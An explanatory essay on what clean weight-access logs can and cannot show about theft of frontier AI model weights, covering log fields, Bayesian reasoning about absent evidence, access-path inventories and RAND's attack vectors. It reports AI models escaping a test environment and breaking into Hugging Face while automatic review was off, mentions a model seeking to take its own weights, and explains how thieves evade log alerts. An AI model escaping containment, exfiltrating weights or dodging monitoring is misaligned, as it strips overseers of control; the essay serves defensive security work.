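# Inferring that model weights were not stolen from access logs that show nothing suspicious

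## What a weight-access log records and what an empty result means

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned during training. Developers store them as files, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, therefore restrict who can read the weights and keep a weight-access log, which records which account read the files and when. A developer can show this log to an outside reviewer and argue that, because it contains no suspicious entries, nobody has stolen the model.

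We can conclude from an access log with no suspicious entries that the weights were not stolen only if every route to the weights is logged, the logging ran without a break, and a theft would look different from ordinary work in the log.

### Why one copy is enough

Running a frontier model is cheap compared with training it. RAND (2024), a US research organization, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weight files avoids that cost. The thief still needs the architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into, but an expert may be able to infer it from the files. The thief also needs hardware to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

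The developer's safeguards also don't protect a stolen copy. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the director of the RAND center behind that study, points out that a developer can monitor its own service but not a copy on someone else's machines, and that a thief can remove a model's trained refusals with some further training. The developer cannot take the copy back. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Because a single successful copy is a complete loss, a reviewer has to examine the worst hour in the record, and a sample of typical days is not enough.

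RAND wrote in 2024 that the weight files of some frontier models already took up a terabyte (a thousand gigabytes) or more, and it expected them to grow. A model's size is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes, so a trillion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each take up two terabytes. Rounding every weight to 4 bits shrinks that model to half a terabyte, and RAND warns that such versions still perform decently. It adds that a portion of some models, perhaps 25 percent, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It advises assuming an effective size at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. For the two-terabyte model, that is 200 gigabytes or less, which fits on a USB stick.

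### One log entry, field by field

A log entry is the record that a system writes for one event. A logged interface is a system that writes an entry each time a person or program reads the weights through it; often it is the storage service that holds the files. Suppose a developer keeps a two-terabyte model named Atlas in 128 files of about 15.6 gigabytes each. One (invented) entry might look like this:

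| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 2026-03-14 02:17:09 UTC |
| Identity | eval-runner-07 |
| Object | atlas/final/part-041-of-128 |
| Action | read |
| Source address | 10.20.4.17 |
| Outcome | success, 15.6 GB returned |

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a common standard for such records. NIST calls for each record to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people, programs or objects involved. The Atlas entry includes the same information, grouped slightly differently. Real logs can contain less. RAND specifies only that, at the lowest of its five security levels, the log include which account accessed the weights and when.

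The log records the time in Coordinated Universal Time so that machines in different places share one clock. When the log shows 02:17 on Saturday, it is still Friday evening in San Francisco, where an engineer working late is no surprise, though access at that hour would look suspicious in London.

The identity in a log entry is an account, which may not correspond to one person. The account eval-runner-07, for example, belongs to a program that runs automated tests, and a dozen engineers may be able to start jobs under it. NIST treats the names of the individuals behind a group account as optional extra information, so a log can meet the basic requirement without naming the person responsible. An intruder who uses a stolen password also appears under the owner's name. It is also possible that no human was involved. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues,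 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach, which treats the AI system itself as an untrusted insider, and mentions the possibility of a model recruiting outside help to take its own weights.

The object named in each log entry is one of the 128 files. A full copy made through this interface therefore leaves at least 128 entries, and a reviewer can count how many of the files an account has read. The reviewer can't do this if the log names only the storage unit, which RAND's lowest level permits.

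The storage service records the same action, "read", whether Atlas is loaded into memory to serve customers, loaded for a test, or copied to a disk.

The source address identifies the machine that requested the file, in this case 10.20.4.17, which is inside the developer's own network. If that machine passes the file to another machine a minute later, the storage service does not record that transfer, so the log does not show where the data ended up.

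The outcome shows whether each read succeeded or the system refused it. Refusals are worth checking because a string of them followed by a success may mean that somebody was trying keys.

### Three meanings of "nothing in the logs"

A developer that reports "nothing in the logs" may mean that the log has no entries, that a search of it found no matches, or that no alarm went off, and each of these supports a different conclusion.

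A log can be empty because logging was turned off. NIST gives the example of an organization that wants its systems to be able to log every file access but leaves the function off except in specific circumstances, because of the burden on performance. Suppose Atlas's research cluster had this logging off from 1 to 20 March, and someone copied all 128 files from it on 12 March. The log for that day would be empty, just as it would be if nobody had accessed the model, so a reviewer couldn't use it to tell whether the model was stolen. The reviewer may well be able to tell that logging was off or broken, because if researchers loaded Atlas from that cluster that day, their programs must have read the files, and working logging would have recorded this.

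A search of the log for unauthorized access has an empty result when it finds nothing. Suppose the March log for one interface contains 40,000 reads of Atlas, and a reviewer searches for reads by accounts outside the approved list and finds none. If the log is complete, no unapproved account read Atlas through that interface in March. But the search checked only the account field, so it would have missed an approved account connecting from an unrecognized machine. NIST lists fields that a search can use, including identities, objects, event types, times, network addresses, and success or failure, but every choice misses some thefts. A reviewer can therefore conclude little from an empty result without knowing the query, the period and the interface.

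An alert is a rule that software applies to log entries as they arrive. Suppose the developer's rule notifies the security team whenever one account reads more than 500 gigabytes in an hour. A thief with an approved account reads one file every three hours. After 16 days the thief has all 128 files without ever reading more than 15.6 gigabytes in an hour, so the rule has never fired. The lack of an alert supports only the claim that no account read more than 500 gigabytes in an hour. It doesn't show that anyone reviewed the log. The log still contains the 128 entries, though, and a search that adds up each account's reads over the month would reveal them. Entries that the system never wrote are a worse problem because no search can find them.

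In 2026, OpenAI's models acted without setting off an automatic alarm, though the case did not involve stolen weights. During tests of their hacking ability, the models escaped their test environment and in July broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that the models ran without the systems that automatically review and block risky activity. An internal team noticed in late May that the models had reached the open internet. OpenAI has since acknowledged that early signals could have prompted a faster response, and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In June, there would have been no flags from automatic review because no such review was running.

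### Unauthorized access, misuse and exfiltration

Access is authorized when the developer's rules allow that person or program to read the weights. An outsider who uses an employee's stolen password has unauthorized access, even though the log lists a permitted account. An employee who is allowed to read the weights for testing, but reads them to sell them, misuses authorized access. Exfiltration means moving a usable copy of the weights outside the developer's control, whoever does it and however they got the files.

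Unauthorized access, misuse of authorized access and exfiltration do not always occur together. An intruder who reads one of Atlas's 128 files before the security team locks the account has gained unauthorized access, but has probably exfiltrated nothing usable. An engineer who opens an unreleased model out of curiosity has misused authorized access, but has exfiltrated nothing. An engineer who loads Atlas for a scheduled test and then copies it from the test machine to a drive in a backpack has exfiltrated it, and the log contains 128 ordinary, successful reads by an approved account.

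A log of reads is most useful for detecting unauthorized access, because a reviewer can compare the accounts in it with the list of approved ones. Even so, this comparison misses someone who uses a stolen password to log in to an approved account. The log is much less useful for detecting misuse, since no field records why someone read a file. It also can't show exfiltration, because each entry is complete once the storage service has returned the data. To find out whether the data then went anywhere, a reviewer needs records of egress, meaning data leaving the developer's network, and some account of what people carried out by hand. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to attack weights gives an idea of how much there is to check.

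The size of this gap depends on how many people can read the weights in full. RAND warns that direct read access "enables trivial copying", and notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals, provide full access. Nevo, in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, puts rough numbers on the danger. Give 50 employees full read access, suppose the developer can be 98 percent confident in each of them, and the chance that none leaks the weights is

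$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36,$$

which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance that somebody does. The 98 percent is an illustration with no data behind it, and the multiplication treats the 50 people as independent of one another. What matters for the log is who does the leaking in this calculation. Every one of them has permission, so a search for unapproved accounts would come back empty each time.

Developers can reduce the number of people whose ordinary-looking log entries could hide exfiltration. One aim of security work, according to Shah and colleagues, is to limit how many people can access weights on their own, and RAND's third security level would let at most 20 people make copies. Even with these limits, a read log still would not record exfiltration.

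### Who reads the logs, and what they get to see

Company staff review the logs first and have the most access. They can query the raw entries, check which jobs were scheduled at the time, and call an engineer whose account looks odd. Even RAND's lowest security level calls for the security team, which may be one person, to review the logs after a breach. Larger teams now use AI for this. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that Hugging Face detected the July intrusion with its own language-model system and then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The weakness of staff review is that the people searching the logs may have set up the logging and may have to answer for what they find.

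Hugging Face reported "no evidence" that anyone had modified its public models, but called its published packages "verified clean". The wording suggests that staff checked the packages themselves, whereas for the models they only searched for signs of modification and found none, which is weaker evidence.

Forensic firms are outside specialists whom a company usually hires once it suspects a breach. They typically receive exports of the raw logs, copies of the affected machines' disks, and time with the staff. They bring an outsider's perspective and experience of other break-ins, but they arrive late and have to work with whatever was logged and kept. The client also normally sets the scope and decides how much of the findings to publish.

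Independent assessors work for people outside the company, such as regulators or the public. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, played a similar role when they examined the OpenAI incident. Assessors can get deep access when their job is to test defenses. At RAND's third security level, an external team authorized to attack the system receives the system's design and code and a set of employee credentials. An assessor reviewing past log entries often gets only an extract, a summary, or a supervised session at someone else's screen.

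NIST calls producing such summaries "audit record reduction", which means condensing the collected records into a form that analysts can use more easily. This is sensible with millions of entries, but it means that somebody chose the filters before the assessor arrived. If the summary contains no suspicious reads, the assessor has an empty result from a search that the developer designed and ran, so the first thing to ask for is the query that produced it.

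## When the absence of a record is evidence that nothing happened

A developer who concludes from an empty result that nobody stole Atlas in March is relying on five premises:

1. The developer knows every access path, meaning every route by which a person, program or device could read a copy of the weights.
2. Each of those paths writes an entry when someone reads the weights through it.
3. Logging ran throughout March, and the entries are still there, unaltered.
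4. The entry left by a theft would look suspicious.
5. The reviewer searched all the entries.

Suppose all five premises are true and somebody stole Atlas in March. The thief must have used a path that the developer knows about, and that path wrote an entry. The entry is still in the log, it looks suspicious, and the search covered it, so the reviewer would have found it. But the reviewer found nothing, so if the premises are true, nobody stole Atlas in March.

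Logic textbooks have long listed reasoning from missing evidence as a fallacy called the "argument from ignorance". The philosopher Douglas Walton argues in *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995) that it is reasonable in some situations and fallacious in others. Hinton, in *On Arguments from Ignorance* (2018), discusses one of Walton's examples, a thorough FBI investigation that finds nothing against a suspect. The agents may conclude that the suspect is innocent only with the added premises that a guilty suspect would have left evidence and that they would have found it. Inferring from a clean access log that no weights were stolen likewise requires the five premises, which together imply that a theft would have left evidence in the log and that reviewers would have found it.

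*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* states this extra premise in general form as "if p were true, then p would be known to be true", and argues that some good arguments from ignorance don't need it. The presumption of innocence may be one of them. A court acquits a defendant when the prosecution hasn't proved its case, whether or not proof would have surfaced if the defendant were guilty. The acquittal rests on a rule about who has to prove what, and doesn't establish that the defendant is innocent. A developer who claims that nobody took the weights is making a factual claim, and that claim needs the premise.

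The developer made the claim that no theft occurred and runs the logs, so it is in the best position to support the five premises. If it instead asks the reviewer to produce evidence of a theft or accept that there was none, the reviewer can decline. Hinton points out that John Locke, writing in 1690, used the phrase "argumentum ad ignorantiam" for this kind of move, in which one side demands that the other accept its proof or supply a better one.

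In practice none of the five is certain. Suppose the reviewer had time to search only 28 of the 31 days in March. If a thief stole the weights that month and was equally likely to do it on any day, there is a 3 in 31 chance, almost 10 percent, that the log entry falls on a day nobody searched. The search could then find nothing even though a theft occurred, so the reviewer can no longer deduce that there was no theft, only estimate the probability. The same is true if one research cluster writes no entries, if a day's records are missing, or if the thief's reads look like an engineer's.

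### How far an empty result lowers the probability of theft

The calculation needs two numbers besides the prior, which is the probability of theft judged before anyone examines the log. The detection probability, c, is the chance that the review would turn up a suspicious entry if there had been a theft. The other number, f, is the chance of an uncleared false alarm, meaning that the review turns up a suspicious entry that nobody can explain even though there was no theft. For example, an engineer reads a file at 02:17 for a good reason, leaves the company, and nobody else knows what the reason was. (A false alarm could also happen to fall in the same month as a theft. For the formula below to be exact, c has to include those cases.)

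If there was a theft, the probability of an empty result is 1 − c. If there was none, it is 1 − f. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after an observation, then gives

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{1-c}{1-f}.$$

Odds are the probability that something happened divided by the probability that it didn't. The prior odds are the odds of theft before the review, and the posterior odds are the odds after the review finds nothing suspicious. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding nothing if there was a theft, divided by the probability of finding nothing if there wasn't.

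Take an invented prior of 2 percent and assume no false alarms, so f = 0. The prior odds are 2/98. With a detection probability of 0.9,

$$\frac{2}{98} \times \frac{1-0.9}{1-0} \approx 0.002,$$

so the residual doubt, the probability of theft that remains, is about 0.2 percent. With a detection probability of 0.3 the fraction is 0.7, and the residual doubt is about 1.4 percent.

If 10,000 developers were in the same position, and thieves had stolen the weights of 200 of them, reviews with a c of 0.9 would catch 180 of the thefts and miss 20. Of the 9,820 developers with an empty result, 20 would have lost their weights. With a c of 0.3, the reviews would miss 140 thefts, so 140 of the 9,940 developers with an empty result would have lost theirs. Both groups of reviewers would report "we found no suspicious entries", but the second group should consider an undetected theft about seven times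 as likely.

False alarms weaken an empty result. If f is 0.2 and c is still 0.9, the likelihood ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.125 and the residual doubt rises from 0.20 to 0.25 percent. The effect is small here because c is much larger than f.

### Testing the slogan

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) uses Bayes' theorem and finds that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually wrong. People often answer claims like the developer's with this slogan, and Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, used it in 2002 about UN inspectors' failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. If someone has searched, and the evidence was more likely to turn up if the thing existed than if it didn't, then finding nothing lowers the probability that it exists. This holds for any prior short of certainty. For the log, the condition is that c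 is greater than f.

If finding a suspicious entry would raise the estimated probability of theft, finding none must lower it. This is because the probability before the review is the average of the two probabilities the reviewer might hold afterwards, weighted by the chance of each result. In the example with c = 0.9, the review has a 1.8 percent chance of finding something, which would make theft certain because there are no false alarms. It has a 98.2 percent chance of finding nothing, which would lower the probability of theft to about 0.2 percent. The weighted average is the original 2 percent. A post on Econlib, an economics website, quotes this proof from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who concludes that absence of evidence is "always evidence of absence", though it may be very weak evidence if the cause seldom produces the sign.

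When c equals f, the likelihood ratio is 1, so an empty log leaves the odds unchanged. Stephens gives the example of bear tracks. Untouched snow around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend staying in the cabin covers up every track, the snow will look untouched whether or not a bear came, so it is no longer evidence. Failing to look has the same effect. While OpenAI's automatic review was not running in June 2026, c and f were both zero for that review, so the lack of flags was no evidence about how the models had behaved.

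A search can also be running and still be unable to detect a theft. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, discusses the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net. Suppose the holes in the net let through every fish shorter than ten inches, and every fish in the catch is longer than that. This is no reason to think that the lake contains only long fish, because the net would have caught only long fish whatever the lake contained. Likewise, a search for accounts outside the approved list finds nothing whether or not someone with an approved account has stolen the weights.

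If c is less than f, an empty result makes theft more likely. For example, if half of all months without a theft leave an unexplained entry, f is 0.5. If a thief would tidy the log afterwards and leave something suspicious only one time in ten, c is 0.1. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and an empty result raises the 2 percent prior to about 3.5 percent. A log much cleaner than the developer's logs usually are is therefore a reason to check whether someone altered it.

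The slogan is correct on one reading. Stephens allows that people who use it may mean only that missing evidence doesn't *prove* absence, which is right whenever any of the five premises is uncertain. Statisticians make a related point when a drug trial finds no difference between the drug and a placebo. The trial may have been too small to detect one. The counterpart of c here is the power of a test, which is its chance of finding an effect that is really there.

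### Silent texts and empty excavations

Historians call this kind of inference an "argument from silence" and have long debated it. When a source doesn't mention an event that it should have mentioned, the historian concludes that the event never happened. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* describes how the philosopher Timothy McGrew divides the argument into three questions: if the event had happened, how likely is it that the author noticed it, that an author who noticed it wrote it down, and that the written record survived and is known to historians? Multiplying the three answers gives an estimate of how likely evidence of the event was to reach us. If a historian initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the event didn't happen, the silence raises that to 79 percent when each answer is 0.9, but to less than 60 percent when each is 0.67.

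The five premises can be multiplied in the same way. Given a theft, one asks how probable it is that the thief used a known path, that this path wrote an entry, that the entry survived, that it looked suspicious, and that the reviewer's search covered it. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps went well, so the steps don't have to be independent of one another. If each is 0.9, then with no false alarms

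$$c = 0.9^5 \approx 0.59,$$

and a 2 percent prior falls only to about 0.8 percent. A reviewer who wants c to be 0.9 needs each step to hold with a probability of about 0.98.

The product also can't be larger than its smallest factor. If 40 percent of thieves would use a path that isn't on the developer's list, c is at most 0.6, however well the developer keeps the log and the reviewer reads it. Finding the missing paths is then much more useful than searching the log more carefully.

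Milstead's main case is an argument from the silence of a second-hand source. In the nineteenth century the critic Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because Eusebius, a later church historian who had read Papias, never mentions that Papias knew them. The argument assumes that if Papias had known them, he would have noticed, recorded and preserved the fact, and Eusebius would then have done the same. There are now six probabilities to multiply. At 0.95 each, Eusebius's silence raises a 50 percent estimate that Papias did not know the Gospels to about 79 percent, but at 0.6 each it hardly changes the estimate.

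An outside assessor who sees only a summary of the log is in a similar position, because the assessor sees a suspicious entry only if the log records it and the developer includes it in the summary. Working from the raw entries removes the second condition, which raises c without any change to the logging.

*Inference from absence* (Wallach, 2019) reports McGrew's conclusion that "there is no limit on the strength of argument from silence". This follows from the formula, because 1 − c can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the detection probability c were 0.99, clean logs would cut the odds of theft a hundredfold. But McGrew thinks historical texts rarely come close to this, since writers leave things out for so many reasons.

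Archaeologists can often make this inference more safely, Wallach explains, because people who live in one place for a generation leave a great deal of pottery, stone and bone, much of it survives, and a careful excavation will usually find some. In the 1930s Marquet-Krause dug at Et-Tell, the supposed site of the biblical city of Ai, and found almost nothing from the Middle and Late Bronze Ages. Many scholars concluded from this that the city's capture, as described in the Bible, did not happen. A larger excavation thirty years later confirmed her result.

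Wallach compares how strongly finding nothing supports absence in different kinds of search. He uses the same likelihood ratio, inverted so that larger numbers favour absence, and assumes a 10 percent chance that a stray trace is present even where nobody lived. With a detection probability of 0.1, typical of searches for rare fossils, finding nothing gives a ratio of 1.1, which is almost no evidence. A surface survey of a field, with a detection probability of 0.2, gives about 1.2, and a proper excavation, with a detection probability of 0.8, gives about 5. For comparison, the log review with c = 0.9 and no false alarms gives 10.

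A full copy of Atlas through the logged interface leaves at least 128 entries, much as an ancient village leaves broken pots. But a thief, unlike the villagers, has a reason to hide the evidence and can choose whichever path leaves the fewest traces. Wallach notes that archaeologists often have difficulty finding nomads, who carried little and moved on, and a skilled thief is more like them than like the villagers. So a detection probability measured on careless intruders may be far too high for careful ones.

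Wallach also warns against generalizing from a local result. For many years, archaeologists found no sign of people in the Americas before about 13,500 years ago at the sites they had studied, which supported a theory about when people first arrived. Finds at other sites have since strongly challenged that theory. Similarly, finding nothing suspicious in the logs of one interface is evidence only about that interface. A conclusion about the developer as a whole needs a calculation that also covers the other paths by which weights could be stolen.

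### Nobody knows the prior

The 2 percent in the example is invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the real figure. RAND's count of one or two irreversible leaks by 2024 includes only those that came to light, so it would miss a theft that the thief kept quiet. There are also few frontier developers, and they have different defenses and different enemies. Historians have the same difficulty when an event may be the only one of its kind, because they then have nothing to calculate a frequency from. Milstead quotes John Lange, who wrote about the argument from silence in 1966, on this problem. A critic can fairly say that a residual doubt of "0.2 percent" is a guess that looks more precise than it is.

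But the reviewer doesn't have to supply the prior. The likelihood ratio contains only c and f, and Sober uses ratios of this kind to define how strong a piece of evidence is. A reviewer can report that an empty result had one chance in ten if there was a theft and was certain if there wasn't, and leave readers to apply this to whatever prior they hold. With f = 0, they would end up here:

| Probability of theft before the review | After an empty result, c = 0.3 | After an empty result, c = 0.9 |
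|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 15% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% |

All of these readers lower their estimates of theft, as Stephens's argument requires, but they end with different estimates. Someone who began at 20 percent because of a known break-in should still think theft more likely after a good review than someone who began at 2 percent did before it. The ratio alone could mislead the first reader, since "ten times less likely" sounds like an all-clear.

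A reader may also act on a small doubt without believing that a theft took place. Walton says that when we don't know whether a gun has bullets in it, we should infer that it is loaded. Hinton objects that we infer only that it *might* be loaded, and handle it accordingly. A developer that still sees a 1.4 percent chance of theft can replace its passwords and search for copies of the model online without claiming that anyone took the weights.

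One weakness of the reply about priors is that c is also partly a matter of judgement. Wallach describes the philosopher Michael Strevens's argument that evidence is less objective the more its likelihoods depend on background assumptions that scientists may assess differently. The five factors in c involve many such assumptions. Milstead handles this in historical cases by using a range from the lowest to the highest probability that someone could reasonably defend. A reviewer who can place c only between 0.3 and 0.9 should report a likelihood ratio between 0.1 and 0.7. Staff can narrow the range by staging some thefts and counting how many the review catches, a kind of test that isn't available for the prior. They can, however, stage only the kinds of theft they have thought of.

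Even a well-tested estimate of c, the chance that the review would catch a theft, depends on who the thief is. Suppose the review would catch a careless employee nine times out of ten and a foreign intelligence service one time in ten. A reader who thinks nine in ten thieves are careless employees should use a c of 0.82, while one who thinks nine in ten work for an intelligence service should use 0.18. If both start with a 2 percent probability of theft, an empty result lowers it to about 0.4 percent for the first reader and 1.6 percent for the second. Reviewers should report a separate likelihood ratio for each kind of thief, because a single overall ratio assumes a particular mix of thieves that readers may not accept.

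## Listing every route to the weights

The developer's first premise is that it knows every access path. Suppose it gives a reviewer a list of the paths to Atlas's weights, with a log for each, and the reviewer finds nothing suspicious in the logs. To conclude that nobody took the weights, the developer has to assume that the list is complete.

Computer scientists call this the closed-world assumption. The name comes from *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977), and the paper's main example is an airline's database of flights and the cities they connect. Someone who finds no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse will conclude that it doesn't. The assumption saves a lot of space, because the airline would otherwise have to record every pair of cities that a flight does not connect. Under the opposite convention, the open-world assumption, a missing entry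 leaves the question unanswered.

Reiter writes that the closed-world assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", and illustrates this with a table of teachers and their students. If the person keeping the table leaves out a pair because they don't know whether that teacher teaches that student, anyone applying the assumption will take the unknown answer to be no. An airline can have total knowledge of its flights because it creates them. A list of access paths is harder to keep complete, since anyone who can read the weight files may be able to copy them somewhere new without telling the person who keeps the list.

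Reiter also shows that the assumption can produce contradictions. If a database records that at least one of two things is true but not which, neither can be proved from it, so the closed-world assumption makes both false and contradicts the record. This could happen with Atlas if the developer knows that it sent a copy to one of two testing firms last year, but nobody remembers which, so neither firm is on the list. A reviewer who treats the list as complete would wrongly conclude that neither firm received a copy. The list should therefore record the uncertainty in its own entry, such as "one of these two firms received a copy".

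### Starting from the copies

The safer way to build the list is to find every copy of the weights, wherever it is, and then ask who could read each one. Starting instead from the systems that the security team runs, and asking who can reach the weights on each, misses any copy on a system that the team doesn't run or has forgotten about.

RAND's catalogue of attack vectors, or methods of getting at weights, includes extra copies of the weights. Some copies are deliberate, such as backups and the local copies that research teams work from, but the security team may not know about them or may protect them poorly. Others are left behind by accident. Training programs save checkpoints, or snapshots of the weights, and some may stay on disk after training ends. A researcher may also forget to delete a temporary copy. Other sensitive data has been stolen through extra copies. An employee of the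 US Department of Veterans Affairs had copies of records on 17.5 million people on a laptop that was stolen, and attackers got Uber's user data from backups kept in a less secure environment.

RAND considers five environments where a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations at other organizations that run the model themselves. Staff can use these as a checklist, starting with training, because every other copy descends from a file that the training program wrote. If Atlas trained for 90 days and the program saved a checkpoint every six hours, it wrote 360 of them, and the last few are probably almost as capable as the finished model. Staff then trace which jobs read these files and where those jobs wrote their results. They should include versions with the weights rounded to fewer bits and models made by training Atlas further,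 since a thief might be satisfied with any of these.

Following the files forward relies on records that may have gaps, so staff should also search the network for copies. At RAND's second security level, a developer must either search regularly for copies that break its rules or have a mechanism that prevents people from making them. A search can look for very large files, or for files whose hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) matches that of a known weight file. Matching hashes will catch a renamed copy but not an encrypted one or one rounded to 4 bits, because any change to the contents changes the hash.

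A network search won't find a copy on a disconnected drive or at another company. To find those, staff need to check storage bills, shipping records, and contracts with cloud partners and outside evaluators. They also need to ask people about copies, preferably in a way that makes it easy to admit to an unapproved one.

For each copy, staff then list everyone and everything that could read it. An (invented) inventory for Atlas might begin like this:

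| Copy | Users and programs | Administrators | Physical handlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights in main storage | Approved researchers, the testing program | Storage administrators, holders of the encryption keys | Data center technicians |
| Training checkpoints | Training engineers, the training program | Administrators of the training cluster | Technicians at the training site |
| Backup | The backup program | Anyone who can restore a backup | The firm that destroys old disks |
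| Machines serving customers | The program that runs the model, engineers who debug it | Administrators of those machines | Technicians who replace failed parts |
| Copy in a partner's cloud | The partner's own programs and engineers | The partner's administrators | The partner's technicians |
| Copy held by an outside evaluator | The evaluator's researchers | The evaluator's IT staff | Anyone who carries or stores its drives |

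Each pairing of a copy with a reader is one access path. The developer showed the reviewer the storage service's log, which covers only the first row. Even in that row, the log may not record a technician removing a disk.

The inventory has to record everyone who *could* read a copy, which can be many more people than have permission. An administrator without permission to read Atlas may be able to grant it to themselves. Experts told RAND that even well-defended systems may give certain people, for instance in operations or the legal department, "break glass" access for emergencies or legal compliance. This access can include all the relevant encryption keys, and it bypasses many of the other defenses. Some of the people who have it know little about technology, which makes them easier to attack.

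People who physically handle the drives, such as a disposal firm's staff, are easy to leave out of the inventory because they have no account on the system. RAND notes several cases in which companies threw out hard drives without properly destroying the data. The disposal firm is much less of a concern if the developer has encrypted the drives and keeps the keys elsewhere, so the inventory should also record where the keys are.

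### Checking the list against known attacks

An inventory built in this way contains the readers that staff have thought of. RAND's catalogue can help them think of more. Its authors interviewed 32 experts and reviewed published sources. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that aren't public. This produced 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

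| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a weakness that someone planted in the encryption |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Reading a less secure copy |
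| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Working out weights from the model's answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Getting data off a computer with no network connection |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Planting a portable device |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through a vendor that has access to the information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or extorting an employee |

An attack vector is a way of getting onto an access path. If a thief bribes the backup administrator for use of their account, bribery is the vector and the account is the path. For each copy in the inventory, staff can ask how a thief would use each of the nine categories of vector against it. For the machines serving customers, the supply chain category might include the company that maintains the cooling system. RAND describes a similar case, in which attackers broke into the US retailer Target by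 first breaking into its heating and air-conditioning contractor, which had access to Target's network.

Two of the AI-specific vectors don't require access to the weight files. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and works out its weights from the answers. In distillation, the attacker uses the answers to train a new model that imitates the original. RAND's experts disagreed about extraction, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible, though researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. The public service therefore belongs on the list, even though customers' queries don't create their own entries in a weight-access log.

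RAND says its list of 38 attack vectors is not exhaustive. It assumes that there are others security experts don't know about, particularly among those available to state hackers. It also judged that eight of the 38 were probably infeasible for the three weakest of its five classes of attacker, but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. A list that covers everything a disgruntled employee could do may therefore still omit routes that an intelligence service would use.

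### A checkpoint that turned up six days late

In response to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI locked down the weights of the main model involved. According to OpenAI's technical report, published that August, staff had reported by July 23 that they had shut down all jobs using this family of research models and locked down the family's weights. Staff then identified another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down on July 29.

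The report describes the checkpoint as "low-traffic". Staff may have found it late because anyone looking for models in use will notice the busy ones first, but a copy that gets few requests is just as useful to a thief.

OpenAI was trying to contain its models, not investigate a theft, but a reviewer of access logs would have had the same problem. If a reviewer had asked on July 24 for the logs of every checkpoint in the family, OpenAI could have handed over clean logs for every checkpoint it knew about. The reviewer could not have learned from those logs that one checkpoint was missing.

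This happened under favourable conditions. Staff knew which family of models they were looking for, executives were following the work, and specialists from the security company CrowdStrike were helping. A routine inventory would probably get less attention. We can't estimate from one late checkpoint how often inventories miss copies, but it shows that staff can honestly say "we have locked down all the weights" and be wrong.

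On July 25, OpenAI also stopped training and running models derived from the main research model. To do this reliably, a developer needs a record of which models were derived from which, and an inventory of copies is a sensible place to keep it.

### Estimating how many paths the list misses

A developer can estimate how many access paths to the weights exist by asking two teams to list them independently and applying capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later make a second catch. If the second catch includes 60 percent of the marked fish, it probably contains about 60 percent of all the fish in the lake.

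Suppose Team A finds 40 paths to Atlas, Team B finds 30, and 24 of these are on both lists. Team B found 24 of Team A's 40 paths, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all the paths there are, its 30 paths are 60 percent of the total, so

$$N = \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50,$$

where N is the estimated number of paths. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different paths, which leaves an estimated 4 that both teams missed.

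The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. If the teams had 22 paths in common, the estimated total would be about 55, and they would have missed about 6 or 7. With 26 in common, they would have missed about 2. The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same path. If one writes "backup administrator" and the other writes "anyone who can restore a backup", somebody has to decide whether those are one path or two. A few such decisions can change the estimate by as much as the number of missed paths.

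A more serious problem is that the method assumes that a path Team A found is no easier for Team B to find than any other path. In practice some paths are obvious to everyone and some are obscure to everyone. Suppose there are really 80 paths, 40 easy and 40 hard. Team A finds 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones, which makes 36 + 4 = 40. Team B finds 65 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones, which makes 26 + 4 = 30. The expected overlap is

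$$40 \times 0.9 \times 0.65 + 40 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 23.8,$$

or about 24. The teams would therefore report the same three numbers as before and estimate that they had missed 4 paths, when they had actually missed 34. The large overlap looks reassuring, but it comes almost entirely from the easy paths.

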